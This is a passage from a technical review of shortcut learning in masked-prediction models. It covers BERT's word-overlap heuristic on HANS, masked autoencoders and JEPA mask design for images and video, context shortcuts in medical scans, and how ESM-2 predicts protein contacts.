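| a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

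BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set but 0% on HANS pairs that swapped the subject and the object. People also find the HANS sentences somewhat hard, but crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "yes" (75%) or "no" (77%), so they weren't relying on word overlap.

The training labels explain much of the failure. MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, so a model could label them correctly with another crude rule.

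When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. BERT might have only memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. Accuracy on one left-out type, with sentences such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", rose from 1% to 93%, but accuracy on left-out passives stayed at 0%.

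### When the overlap rule appears

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) asked whether BERT already has these rules before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT-large on MNLI sets of different sizes and turned each test question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They applied two probes to the model's representations of these statements.

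Unlike the supervised probe, which was trained on the correct answers, Contrast Consistent Search is unsupervised, so if it succeeds, it can't have learned the task from labels. It looks for a direction in the representations that marks one statement of each pair as true and the other as false, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

| Fine-tuning examples | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MNLI |
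|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | just over 50% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% | 69% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% | 70% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% | 65% |
| 8,000 from MNLI and 8,000 from HANS | 83% | 83% | 84% |

The unsupervised probe's accuracy on HANS stayed close to 50% however many MNLI examples BERT had seen, but reached 62% after the mixed training. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux treat a gap between MNLI and HANS accuracy as a sign of the overlap rules. They conclude that the rules are absent after pretraining and emerge mostly in the last few layers, when fine-tuning uses more than about 1,000 examples.

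I think the table supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Both pretrained scores were near 60%, so the probe could barely judge entailment and had little chance of finding a flawed way to do it. DeBERTa's pretrained scores support the first half somewhat better, because they were higher (68% on MNLI and 70% on HANS) and also showed no gap in MNLI's favour. The drop on HANS at 8,000 examples, followed by a recovery at 16,000, is unexplained. Every model made five passes through its data, so larger sets also meant more training, from about 20 updates for the smallest set (25 examples) to 10,000 for the largest. The number of examples may therefore not be what mattered.

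A more direct method is to give the pretrained model the question as a fill-in-the-blank prompt. In *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022), BERT without fine-tuning answered 57.5% of HANS questions correctly when the answer was "yes" and 53.1% when it was "no". After fine-tuning on a few dozen labelled examples, the figures were 98.3% and 3.3%. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) found the same result and suggests that small training sets contain almost no counterexamples to the surface pattern.

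BERT was hardly better than guessing before fine-tuning here too, so it may have shown no bias partly because it could barely do the task. But during fine-tuning it clearly came to favour the rule over the surface pattern, well before it had seen 1,000 examples. Perhaps a model's answers can change before a probe finds much difference in its representations.

BERT keeps some of the information it needs for HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI. After 16,000 examples, its own answers on HANS were still at chance, while a supervised probe got 72% right. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from the labels used to train it, since an unsupervised probe found almost nothing.

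### Can masked pretraining protect against single-word cues?

Masked pretraining may make models less likely to learn some shortcuts. Chiang (2023) developed this argument from a 2021 preprint in *On a Benefit of Masked Language Model Pretraining*. Suppose a word usually predicts a label, but its context always determines the label. In hate speech detection, the word might be "gay", which appears in many hateful posts but also in many harmless ones. A model trained only on labels tends to use the word, because one word is easier to learn from than a whole context.

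Masked prediction teaches a model to estimate $\Pi = P(W \mid C)$, the probability of each possible word given its context. Chiang proved that if these estimates are perfect, they tell us at least as much about the label as the word does:

$$I(\Pi; Y) \ge I(W; Y).$$

The inequality above holds because $\Pi$ contains everything the context reveals about the word, so the word and the context are independent given $\Pi$. Since the context determines the label, the word also adds no information about the label given $\Pi$. Therefore $H(Y \mid \Pi) = H(Y \mid \Pi, W) \le H(Y \mid W)$, which is equivalent to that inequality.

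Suppose Chiang's toy model has 50 equally likely contexts, half with each label. The word matches the label in 46 of them and is random in the other four, so predicting the label from either the word or $\Pi$ is right 96% of the time. But $\Pi$ also shows which four contexts are random, because it gives both words a probability of 0.5 there. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.08 bits with $\Pi$ and 0.24 bits with the word.

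Chiang also proved that learning from $\Pi$ can be about as fast as learning from the word, then trained small networks on the toy task. With 500 contexts and a word that was a correct cue 96% of the time, a two-layer network needed 1,953 steps on average to get every case right. After pretraining to predict the hidden word from the context, it needed 857. When the word was useless as a cue, pretraining made almost no difference (392 steps without it, 407 with).

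Chiang used two tasks with real text. In one, a model had to find names in news text, where it could memorise the names it had seen. In the other, it had to detect hate speech in a dataset where every hateful training example mentioned a minority identity. Chiang pretrained BERT-base networks on each task's text with different masking rules, then fine-tuned them.

| Pretraining | F1 on unfamiliar names | Harmless posts with identity words flagged as hateful |
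|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 46.3% |
| Normal masking | 56.5 | 25.1% |
| Masking that spares some random words | 56.5 | 25.7% |
| Masking that always spares the cue words | 53.2 | 32.5% |

The training runs in the last two rows hid the same number of words on average, so the difference between their results should come from learning to predict the cue words. That supports Chiang's explanation, but the difference is only about a fifth of pretraining's benefit on names (3.3 of 17.8 points) and a third of its benefit on hate speech (6.8 of 20.6 points). Most of the improvement came even when the model never had to predict a cue word. All the networks, including the one in the first row, used word vectors from the original BERT, so none started entirely from scratch.

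Chiang acknowledges a gap in the theory. A pretrained model also learns to predict all the other words, and it may use the cue word to do so. "Gay" can then influence the decision through the model's predictions for its neighbours. In practice, a fine-tuned model also receives the whole sentence unmasked, so it doesn't have to use $\Pi$.

These results are compatible with the failures on labelled data. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did on the questions that were easy for BERT. Chiang's theory would predict this, but BERT also had other cues to use. The overlap rule in HANS depends on a relationship between two sentences rather than on a single word, and the theory doesn't cover such relationships. For question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on misleading cues, though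 there were exceptions, including RoBERTa-large on some cues.

### Is pretraining or the labelled data to blame?

BERT might fail HANS because it never learned the relevant grammar, or because training on MNLI didn't teach it to use what it had learned. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to distinguish these explanations. If BERT lacks the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction. If it has the grammar but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should also improve its answers on others.

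They took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and the object, and labelled the result as not following from the original. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added up to 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's 297,000 training examples and fine-tuned BERT again. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS questions where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

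| HANS questions | MNLI alone | With 1,215 swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All word-overlap questions | 28% | 73% |
| Sentences with phrases such as "behind the manager" | 41% | 89% |
| Passives | not given | 13% |

Accuracy on sentences with relative clauses also rose, from 33% to 83%, although none of the added pairs were designed to teach relative clauses. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding shuffled sentences with random labels brought no improvement, so making word overlap a less reliable cue was not enough. BERT must already have learned most of the grammar of these constructions, and the main problem was the labelled data.

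Even adding passive examples directly left accuracy on passives at 1%, so Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not have taught it enough about them. The added examples may also have been poorly suited to teaching the construction, because a model can spot a passive from the word "by" and apply a special rule.

Changing only the labelled data can't show how much different pretraining would have helped. Warstadt and colleagues tested that by varying the amount of pretraining text, and Chiang by varying the masking. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) varies both pretraining and instruction data. It fine-tunes two pretrained models on each other's instruction data and compares the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. If models with the same pretraining have more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, the biases probably come from pretraining.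 The opposite result would make the instruction data the likelier source.

The same design would suit masked models. Researchers could pretrain two models with different mask schedules, then fine-tune each on MNLI with and without the swapped pairs. If the pairs helped both models equally, the labels would be the main cause of the failure. If one model needed far fewer pairs, the difference would be due to its pretraining. Clean labels alone wouldn't show whether the labels or pretraining caused the failure. *LEVI* (2024) cites a theoretical result that fine-tuning may fail to remove misleading associations from pretraining even when the labelled data don't contain them.

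## What are the shortcuts when the hidden input is part of an image or video?

In a photograph, a network can use neighbouring pixels as a shortcut, much as it uses familiar phrases in text. It can fill a small gap in a blue sky by interpolation, which means blending the colours and continuing the lines at the gap's edges. In video, it can fill in a missing frame by copying the next one, which is usually almost the same.

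Kaiming He and colleagues saw this redundancy as a main difference between masked prediction in images and in text. BERT's masking rate of 15% would make most gaps in an image trivial to fill. At that rate, the four patches that share an edge with a hidden patch are all hidden too in only about 1 in 2,000 cases, compared with about a third of cases at a rate of 75%.

### Watermarks and colour fringes

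Vision researchers had found shortcuts before masked prediction became popular, in other training tasks that need no human labels. In one task, a program rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the rotation. Researchers hoped that this would require recognising objects, since a person has to recognise a dog to know which way up it goes. But a network can also use a watermark or logo to tell which way is up, as *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) describes.

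In another puzzle, a network must work out where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another. Camera lenses leave coloured fringes, nearly invisible to people, that help it do this. Lines that continue from one patch into the next also help.

To measure how much a shortcut harms what a network learns, Minderer and colleagues added a small arrow to the corner of each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They trained a network on the rotation puzzle, froze it and trained a simple classifier on its representations. The classifier recognised 81.8% of the pictures when the training images had no arrows. When they had arrows, the network solved the puzzle by reading them and learned almost nothing else, so the classifier recognised only 17.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

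To fix this, they added a second network, called a lens, that makes small changes to each image before the first network receives it. Training rewards the lens for making the puzzle harder and penalises it for changing the image much. The lens learned to erase the arrows, and accuracy recovered to 76.8%. On ordinary photographs, the lens improved the representations for all four puzzles they tried.

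Minderer and colleagues define a shortcut as a feature that makes the training task easy to solve, so a shortcut can still be useful for other tasks. A dog's eyes, for example, reveal how a photograph has been rotated, but they also help in recognising dogs. Even a watermark is useful if the task is to detect watermarks. The researchers therefore combine representations learned with and without the lens instead of discarding the easy features.

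### Hiding three quarters of the image

In the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues, the encoder receives only the quarter of the image patches that remain visible. A smaller decoder then predicts the pixels from the encoder's output and markers for the missing positions. After training, researchers discard the decoder and use the encoder on complete images.

He and colleagues tested the encoder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. As they raised the masking rate to 75%, the accuracy of a linear probe on the frozen encoder rose from 54.6% to 73.5%. After fine-tuning the whole encoder, any rate between 40% and 80% worked well. The shape of the hidden region also mattered:

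| What is hidden | Share of the image | Linear probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 75% | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| Large blocks | 50% | 72.3% | 83.9% |
| Large blocks | 75% | 63.9% | 82.8% |
| All but one patch in four, in a regular grid | 75% | 66.0% | 84.0% |

The grid leaves a visible patch beside every gap, so interpolation works well and the encoder learns less. Large blocks at 75% seem to fail because much of what they hide is too far from anything visible to predict. Fine-tuning shrinks all these differences.

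Random masking at 75% doesn't completely prevent interpolation, since about two-thirds of the hidden patches have a visible patch along at least one edge. In *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the encoder begins to group an image's patches by colour and texture very early in training. They also found that, after about 50 passes through the data, the decoder's attention gave more weight to the markers for missing patches than to the visible patches. They interpret this as the point where the decoder moves beyond simple interpolation, because the markers by then hold information about the whole image. Attention weights are indirect evidence of that, and grouping patches by texture requires much less than recognising an object such as a dog.

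### How the mask sets the level of what a network learns

*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) explains the effect of the mask by treating an image as the product of a hierarchy of latent variables. For example, "dog" at the top determines a head and a body, the head determines ears and a nose, and these determine the pixels. Each level also adds random detail such as texture. To predict the hidden parts of the image, the network needs whatever information they share with the visible parts.

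If the mask hides one patch of a dog's nose, the rest of the nose supplies its colour and texture. If it hides the whole head, the head and the visible body are linked mainly by belonging to a dog, so the network has to represent something like "dog". But if the mask leaves only a scrap of one ear visible, that scrap again shares mostly colour and texture with the rest of the ear. Kong and colleagues proved that a masked autoencoder can completely recover the information shared by the hidden and visible parts, assuming among other things that each step of the hierarchy is reversible. Their theory therefore predicts that very low and very high masking rates both lead to low-level features.

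They trained encoders at five masking rates and fitted linear probes to ImageNet photographs. They then tested the same probes on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose most of its colour and texture. The last column gives the share of decisions that matched the shape when images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

| Share hidden | Photographs | Sketches | Decisions by shape |
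|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 7.3% | 14% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 10.3% | 25% |
| 50% | 60.1% | 12.6% | 25% |
| 75% | 67.4% | 15.5% | 26% |
| 90% | 63.0% | 10.5% | 20% |

The decline at 90% fits the theory, but Kong and colleagues go too far when they describe the encoder trained at 90% as similar to the one trained at 10%. The 90% encoder beats the 10% encoder by more than 15 points on photographs, and it even beats the one trained at 50%. The last column shows that even the best encoder followed texture about three-quarters of the time.

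Enlarging the masked squares helped more with sketches. With 75% of the image hidden, widening the squares from 8 to 32 pixels raised accuracy on sketches from 10.7% to 28.3%. Kong and colleagues write that the largest squares hurt accuracy on photographs, but the scores they report rise from 69.0% to 73.3%. A network can still fill in the edges of a large gap from neighbouring pixels, so they suggest leaving those edges out of the loss.

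### Good reconstructions, poor recognition

The loss also counts every pixel equally, a problem that changing the mask doesn't fix. The brightness of the sky affects thousands of pixels, while the shape of a bird's beak may affect a few dozen. Predicting the sky correctly therefore reduces the squared error much more than predicting the beak correctly, even though the beak is more useful for identifying the species.

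Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, made this argument precise with principal components. These are patterns of pixel variation, ranked by how much of the variation in a set of images each accounts for. They filtered the photographs in TinyImagenet to keep only some of the components, then trained a network with labels to classify the filtered images. The network reached 45% accuracy with the top components, which account for 90% of the variation, and 55% with the bottom components, which account for only 20%.

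Networks trained to reconstruct images learned the top components first and the bottom ones far more slowly. This would explain why a masked autoencoder's representations keep improving long after its reconstructions look good.

It also means that reconstruction error is a poor guide to recognition. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories, giving one of each pair an extra signal from the labels. Both members of a pair reached the same reconstruction error, on training images and on new ones, but classification accuracy at a given error ranged from about 50% to almost 90%.

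Why should masking help at all, then? Balestriero and LeCun compared it with another way to damage an image, adding random noise to every pixel. In a linear network with room for only $K$ components, the value of keeping a component with variance $\lambda$ under noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda + \sigma^2}.$$

This value always increases with $\lambda$. For components with variances of 9 and 1, noise of variance 4 gives values of about 6.2 and 0.2, so the first still ranks higher. Because the network keeps the same components however strong the noise is, such noise provably can't improve classification in this setting.

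Masking can change which components rank highest, though not necessarily for the better. If a program hides each pixel independently three-quarters of the time, a given pixel is visible in a quarter of cases, but a given pair is visible together in only a sixteenth. Masking therefore weakens the relations between pixels more than the variation of each pixel by itself. By one measure, masking brought reconstruction and classification closer together on the varied photographs of CIFAR-100, but most forms of masking reduced their agreement on handwritten Arabic digits, where it was already high. The best size for the hidden squares also differed between datasets.

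### Where pixel targets do well

The argument against predicting pixels depends on what the representation is used for. TinyImagenet's labels name the main object, so the sky is a distraction, but a robot judging distances needs information about surfaces, edges and shading.

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when each kind of target is preferable for linear models. They divided the data into useful features and irrelevant ones, such as the background. When the irrelevant features are weak, reconstruction is better because it needs less careful tailoring of the image alterations. When they are strong, comparing representations is better. More data doesn't remove the problem of irrelevant features for either method, though it does when people supply labels. The theory covers methods that bring together the representations of two altered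 copies of an image, which is related, but not identical, to predicting latent targets behind a mask.

Pixel prediction has also improved. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a mask removes single patches, a masked autoencoder can produce plausible results by copying from nearby ones. The paper's model, Pixio, hides blocks of 4 by 4 patches, much as PMI-masking hides whole phrases. The paper advises against blocks of 8 by 8 because their contents become unpredictable. Pixio also has a deeper decoder. In a large masked autoencoder with 32 encoder layers, the researchers found the most useful representations in layer 20, and they suspected that the later layers were reconstructing pixels, a task meant for the decoder.

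Pixio, trained on 2 billion images from the web, estimated distances in indoor photographs more accurately than DINOv3, a leading encoder trained with latent targets. With both encoders frozen, Pixio's typical error was 0.27 metres and DINOv3's was 0.32, while the original masked autoencoder's was 0.47. Pixio was also better than DINOv3 at reconstructing scenes in three dimensions and about as good at labelling the regions of an image. These tasks all depend on detail, so the results don't contradict Balestriero and LeCun on recognition. The improvement over the original masked autoencoder can't be attributed to the larger blocks alone, because Pixio also has a different decoder and training data.

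### How a latent target can keep a shortcut alive

Networks that predict latent representations depend on the choice of mask even more than networks that predict pixels, although they don't have to reproduce every visual detail. I-JEPA's reported ImageNet accuracy with few labels was 54.2% when training hid four large blocks and 17.6% when it hid random patches.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, offer an explanation. Let $x_C$ be the visible patches, $f$ the encoder and $t$ the target representation. With the best possible predictor and a squared-error loss, the remaining loss is the average variance of $t$ given the encoder's output, and it can't go below the variance given the visible patches themselves:

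$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[t \mid f(x_C)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[t \mid x_C].$$

The loss only trains the encoder to preserve information that helps predict $t$. If local interpolation already predicts $t$ about as well as anything can, the encoder can nearly minimise the loss without representing objects.

When a model predicts pixels, the targets stay the same throughout training. In I-JEPA, they come from a slowly moving average of the encoder, so they change as the encoder does. If the encoder represents mostly local colour and texture early in training, the targets will too, and with random masks, the nearest visible patches predict them well. The loss is then low, so the encoder and its targets stay as they are. Xie and Alanwar call such a shortcut self-consistent. Unlike the collapse in which every image gets the same representation, this shortcut leaves representations that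 still distinguish images, but by the wrong features.

### Measuring what a mask hides

To predict which masks allow this, Xie and Alanwar treat masking as a linear measurement. Any image can be written as a sum of simple square patterns of different sizes, called wavelets, such as a square that is light on one half and dark on the other. Let $P_C$ be the operation that keeps only the visible pixels, and let $\psi$ be a pattern that lies entirely inside the hidden region. Then for any number $c$,

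$$P_C(x + c\,\psi) = P_C\,x.$$

Adding any amount of the pattern leaves every visible pixel unchanged, so the visible pixels alone don't determine how much of it the image contains. A method that assumes only that images are smooth would naturally estimate zero. A network can do better only if it has learned something about what images contain.

A hole can hide a pattern 64 pixels wide only if a square of that size fits inside it. A long strip 16 pixels tall never hides one, however large its area. This matters because coarse patterns carry most of the variation in photographs, with about 70% in those at least 32 pixels wide. Xie and Alanwar therefore score a mask by how many coarse squares it hides completely:

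$$\nu = \sum_{s \in \{32,\,64,\,128\}} w_s \; \frac{\text{squares of width } s \text{ that touch a target and contain nothing visible}}{\text{squares of width } s \text{ that touch a target}}.$$

The weights $w_s$ are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46, proportional to the variation at each size. If a mask fully hides 40% of the 32-pixel squares, 10% of the 64-pixel squares and none of the largest, its score is $0.24 \times 0.4 + 0.30 \times 0.1 \approx 0.13$. The calculation needs no training and takes about a millisecond.

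### Eight ways to hide the same amount

They tested the score on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training photographs in 100 categories. Each image had 196 patches. With every type of mask, the encoder received 76 patches and the model predicted 92 others, so the masks differed only in arrangement. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on networks trained with either I-JEPA's latent targets or pixel targets.

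| Arrangement of hidden targets | Score $\nu$ | Latent targets | Pixel targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal strips, one patch tall | 0.02 | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Evenly dispersed patches | 0.02 | 42.0% | 53.1% |
| Random patches | 0.03 | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Twelve small blocks | 0.10 | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Four blocks | 0.18 | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Two blocks | 0.26 | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| Quadrants | 0.31 | 57.0% | 55.5% |
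| One block | 0.35 | 62.9% | 58.3% |

Strips did as badly as random patches, even though they are continuous and cover the same area as the blocks, so neither property explains why blocks did better. Standard methods for repairing damaged photographs, which use no knowledge of objects, also restored strips and random patches much more accurately than large blocks.

Across mask arrangements, accuracy varied by 25 points with latent targets and by 7 with pixel targets. Latent targets were better for the four arrangements with the highest scores and worse by 10 to 14 points for the others. Predicting latent targets therefore doesn't by itself lead a network to learn about objects. With a poor mask, a network trained this way learns less about them than one that predicts pixels.

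Interpolation even works directly on representations. Xie and Alanwar froze DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3, and predicted its representations of hidden patches. A trained network did slightly worse than a weighted average of the four nearest visible patches' representations when the masks were random, but clearly better when the masks consisted of four blocks.

Hiding more doesn't always help, as the quadrants show. Xie and Alanwar propose a second condition, that enough of the hidden patches have visible content nearby. They can't separate the two conditions on images, because masks that hide more coarse content almost always leave less visible content near the hidden patches. Their score also ranks the masks no better than an older, simpler measure, the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one.

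Two further experiments support the score more directly. In the first, they drew 16 placements of four blocks for each image and trained on the one with either the highest or the lowest score. The high-scoring placements gave 6.5 points more on average and did better in all five pairs of runs. In the second, they built two sets of four-block masks with the same average distance and the same largest hidden square but different scores, and predicted in advance that the higher-scoring set would do better. It reached 64.1%, against 56.7% for the lower-scoring set, though they left one of the three lower-scoring runs out of the average because it collapsed.

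### What happens when the target stops moving

If the shortcut depends on a target network that changes during training, freezing the target should prevent it. To test this, Xie and Alanwar froze the target network from a finished four-block run and trained new encoders to predict its representations. They decided beforehand that a gap of at most 8 points between random masks and blocks would support their explanation, and a gap of 15 or more would count against it.

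| Target network | Random patches | Four blocks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average of the encoder | 42.1% | 61.2% | 19.1 |
| Frozen | 67.3% | 68.8% | 1.5 |

(The first row differs slightly from the earlier table because these runs used different hardware.)

Random masks worked almost as well as blocks once the encoder could no longer influence its own targets. The random-mask encoder also had the easier task, with a final loss of 0.116 against 0.161 for the block-mask encoder, so the benefit of block masks can't come just from making prediction harder. But the frozen network that supplied the targets was itself trained with block masks, so its targets already described objects. Xie and Alanwar expect part of the gap to return if the frozen network is trained with random masks, but they haven't yet tested this.

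Mixing the two kinds of mask gives further evidence. When a quarter of the images had random masks and the rest had block masks, accuracy was 52.8%, about 6 points below the weighted average of the two runs that each used only one kind. The images with random masks may have pulled the shared targets towards colour and texture, which would also worsen what the model learned from the images with block masks.

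### Copying from the next frame

In video, the hidden region has to extend through time as well as space. VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video, hides the same patches in every frame so that the network can't copy a missing patch from the next one. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), it combines these "tubes" with a high masking rate because adjacent frames contain so much of the same information. V-JEPA extends latent targets to video, predicting learned representations instead of pixels. The survey adds that learned targets direct a network towards meaning and motion but also pass on the biases of the network that produces them.

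Xie and Alanwar trained small V-JEPA-style networks on UCF101, a set of short clips of human actions, and again fitted linear probes.

| What is hidden | 50% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | 33.7% | 31.3% |
| Random patches in space and time | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Blocks in new places at each time step | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Four blocks in the same place throughout | 41.7% | 36.2% |

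Hiding whole frames leaves the largest possible gap in space, but it gave the worst results at both masking rates. With half of the clip hidden, whole frames were also the easiest to fill in by copying from neighbouring frames. Hiding fixed blocks worked best at 50%, as the theory predicts, but accuracy varied by about two points between runs, so the only clear result is that hiding whole frames was worst.

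When masks hide 90% of the input, the main difficulty is that many targets lie far from any visible patch. V-JEPA's block masks scored 36.0%. Revealing 100 of the hidden patches inside the blocks left almost no target far from a visible patch and raised the score to 48.7%. Hiding 100 more patches outside the blocks lowered it to 33.7%.

V-JEPA's developers found that hiding blocks worked better than hiding random tubes. Xie and Alanwar found the reverse, possibly because their networks and datasets were much smaller. All their image and video results come from one type of small network, one dataset for each medium, and usually two runs per setting.

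The account fails for sound. Xie and Alanwar trained the same kind of network on spectrograms, which show how the energy at each pitch changes over time, and tested it on recognising everyday noises. Accuracy was 64.3% with random masks and 52.6% with four-block masks. Across eight kinds of mask, accuracy had almost no relation to how much coarse content was hidden. Much of a spectrogram's energy is in patterns that last a long time and cover all pitches, so copying along the time axis can restore about the same amount whichever mask is used.

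### When the surroundings reveal too little

A hole can also hide something that no amount of knowledge would recover. Chest scans are an example, because a small lump in a lung may leave no trace in the tissue around it. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *JECT*, call the result the context shortcut. If the visible tissue implies a probability $\pi$ that the hidden region contains a lump, the best prediction under a squared-error loss is

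$$\pi\,\mu_{\text{lump}} + (1-\pi)\,\mu_{\text{normal}},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average representation of that kind of region. If lumps occur in 2% of such regions and the context gives no further clue, the prediction is 98% normal tissue. The error on the rare lump stays large, but nothing the encoder could extract from the visible tissue would reduce it, so the loss doesn't teach the encoder to represent lumps.

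Ko and colleagues hid known abnormalities in scans left out of training and used a probe to look for them in the network's predictions. The probe scored 0.893 when the abnormality was visible and 0.861 when it was hidden, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hiding the abnormality lowered the score, as expected, but only slightly, so the surroundings evidently still contained a good deal of information about it.

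They then gave the predictor the radiologist's written report. The predictor could now fill in the hidden abnormality, but the encoder's score on a similar test of its own representations barely improved, from 0.886 to 0.892, because the report supplied what the encoder would otherwise have had to learn. When they also trained the encoder to predict the report's contents from the complete scan, its score rose to 0.959. That training signal came from radiologists' descriptions rather than from the hidden parts of the image.

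## Do protein models learn how proteins fold, or look up familiar motifs?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, and biologists write each of the 20 kinds as a letter. A protein language model trains on these strings of letters much as BERT trains on sentences. ESM-2, a widely used family of these models, is trained to predict a hidden 15% or so of the amino acids from the rest (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). Proteins make a good test of masked prediction because the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and researchers can measure which amino acids touch without reference to the training text. It is harder to settle whether a model has learned what a sentence means.

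The letters also contain indirect evidence of the shape. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often spoils the fold unless the other changes too. When biologists line up related proteins from many species, touching positions therefore tend to vary together. AlphaFold2, a structure predictor from Google DeepMind, receives such an alignment for each protein. ESMFold, which adds a structure-predicting network to ESM-2, receives only one sequence, yet its predictions are also very accurate.

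Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, considered three explanations for how ESM-2 predicts contacts. The model might have learned the physics of folding. It might store separate statistics for each protein family, recognise a sequence's family and retrieve that family's contacts. Or it might store statistics for pairs of motifs, which are short stretches of sequence that different families can share, and predict a contact wherever it finds both motifs in a stored pair.

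Earlier work had cast doubt on the physics explanation because ESM-2 does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the number of relatives shouldn't affect the accuracy of a model that has learned physics. This is a little too strict, since a model could learn physics imperfectly and do best on the kinds of proteins it has seen most often. A better test uses inputs for which physics and familiarity would lead to different predictions.

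### Proteins with a piece missing

Cells can make several versions of a protein from one gene by splicing its RNA in different ways, and some versions lack a piece from the middle of a folded region. The model's input for such a version is almost the same as for the full protein, but the protein itself may be physically very different because the missing piece may have been holding the rest together.

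Zhang and colleagues collected 18 of these variants and predicted their structures with AlphaFold2, ESMFold and OmegaFold, another predictor built on a protein language model. One was myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, with two of its helices missing. All three programs predicted that the rest would keep the shape it has in the complete protein. The predicted positions differed from the measured ones by 0.49 to 1.01 ångströms on average, less than a typical carbon-carbon bond length.

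That shape is implausible because it exposes a patch of water-avoiding amino acids that the two missing helices normally cover. A real chain would more likely unfold or take some other shape. The programs made the same kind of error on many of the other variants, generally with high confidence.

Nobody has measured the structures of these variants, however, so the case against the predictions rests on what is physically likely. AlphaFold2's errors also show that the problem isn't specific to masked prediction. All three programs include parts trained on known structures, mostly of proteins that do fold. The mistakes could come from those parts rather than from what ESM-2 learned by filling in amino acids.

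### Reading contacts from the model itself

To examine ESM-2 without any training on structures, Zhang and colleagues devised the categorical Jacobian. It measures how much changing one amino acid affects the model's predictions everywhere else. For a protein $x$ with $L$ amino acids, it works as follows:

1. Run ESM-2 on the protein and record its score for each of the 20 amino acids at every position. Call this table $f(x)$.
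2. Replace the amino acid at position $i$ with amino acid $a$ and record the new table, $f(x_{i \to a})$. Do this for every position and every amino acid, which takes 4,000 runs for a protein of 200.
3. Subtract the original table from each new one. The result is $J_{i,a,j,b} = f(x_{i \to a})_{j,b} - f(x)_{j,b}$, the effect of putting $a$ at position $i$ on the score for $b$ at position $j$.
4. Centre these numbers around zero and average the effect of $i$ on $j$ with that of $j$ on $i$. Then combine the 400 numbers for each pair of positions into one:

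$$m_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J_{i,a,j,b}^2}.$$

5. Some positions respond to almost any change, so subtract the score expected from each position's general responsiveness:

$$c_{ij} = m_{ij} - \frac{\sum_{i'} m_{i'j}\,\sum_{j'} m_{ij'}}{\sum_{i',j'} m_{i'j'}}.$$

Suppose the scores involving one position add up to 10, those involving another add up to 20, and the whole table adds up to 400. The expected score for that pair is $10 \times 20 / 400 = 0.5$, and subtracting it from a raw score of 2 gives 1.5. The pairs with the highest final scores are the predicted contacts.

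The idea resembles the one Zhang and Hashimoto used to find grammatical links in BERT. "Categorical" means the method swaps whole amino acids. An ordinary Jacobian uses tiny numerical changes to the input, which gave less accurate contact predictions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 proteins with known structures, using the version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters. They counted two amino acids as in contact if their central carbon atoms were less than 10 ångströms apart, and considered only pairs more than 24 positions apart in the chain. For each protein, they calculated precision as the share of the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs that were in contact, where $L$ is the number of amino acids in the protein. For a protein of 200 amino acids, a precision of 0.80 means that 80 of the top 100 pairs are in contact.

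| Method | Input | Trained on known structures? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | alignment of related proteins | no | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | one sequence | no | 0.80 |
| Contact head added to ESM-2 | one sequence | yes | 0.87 |

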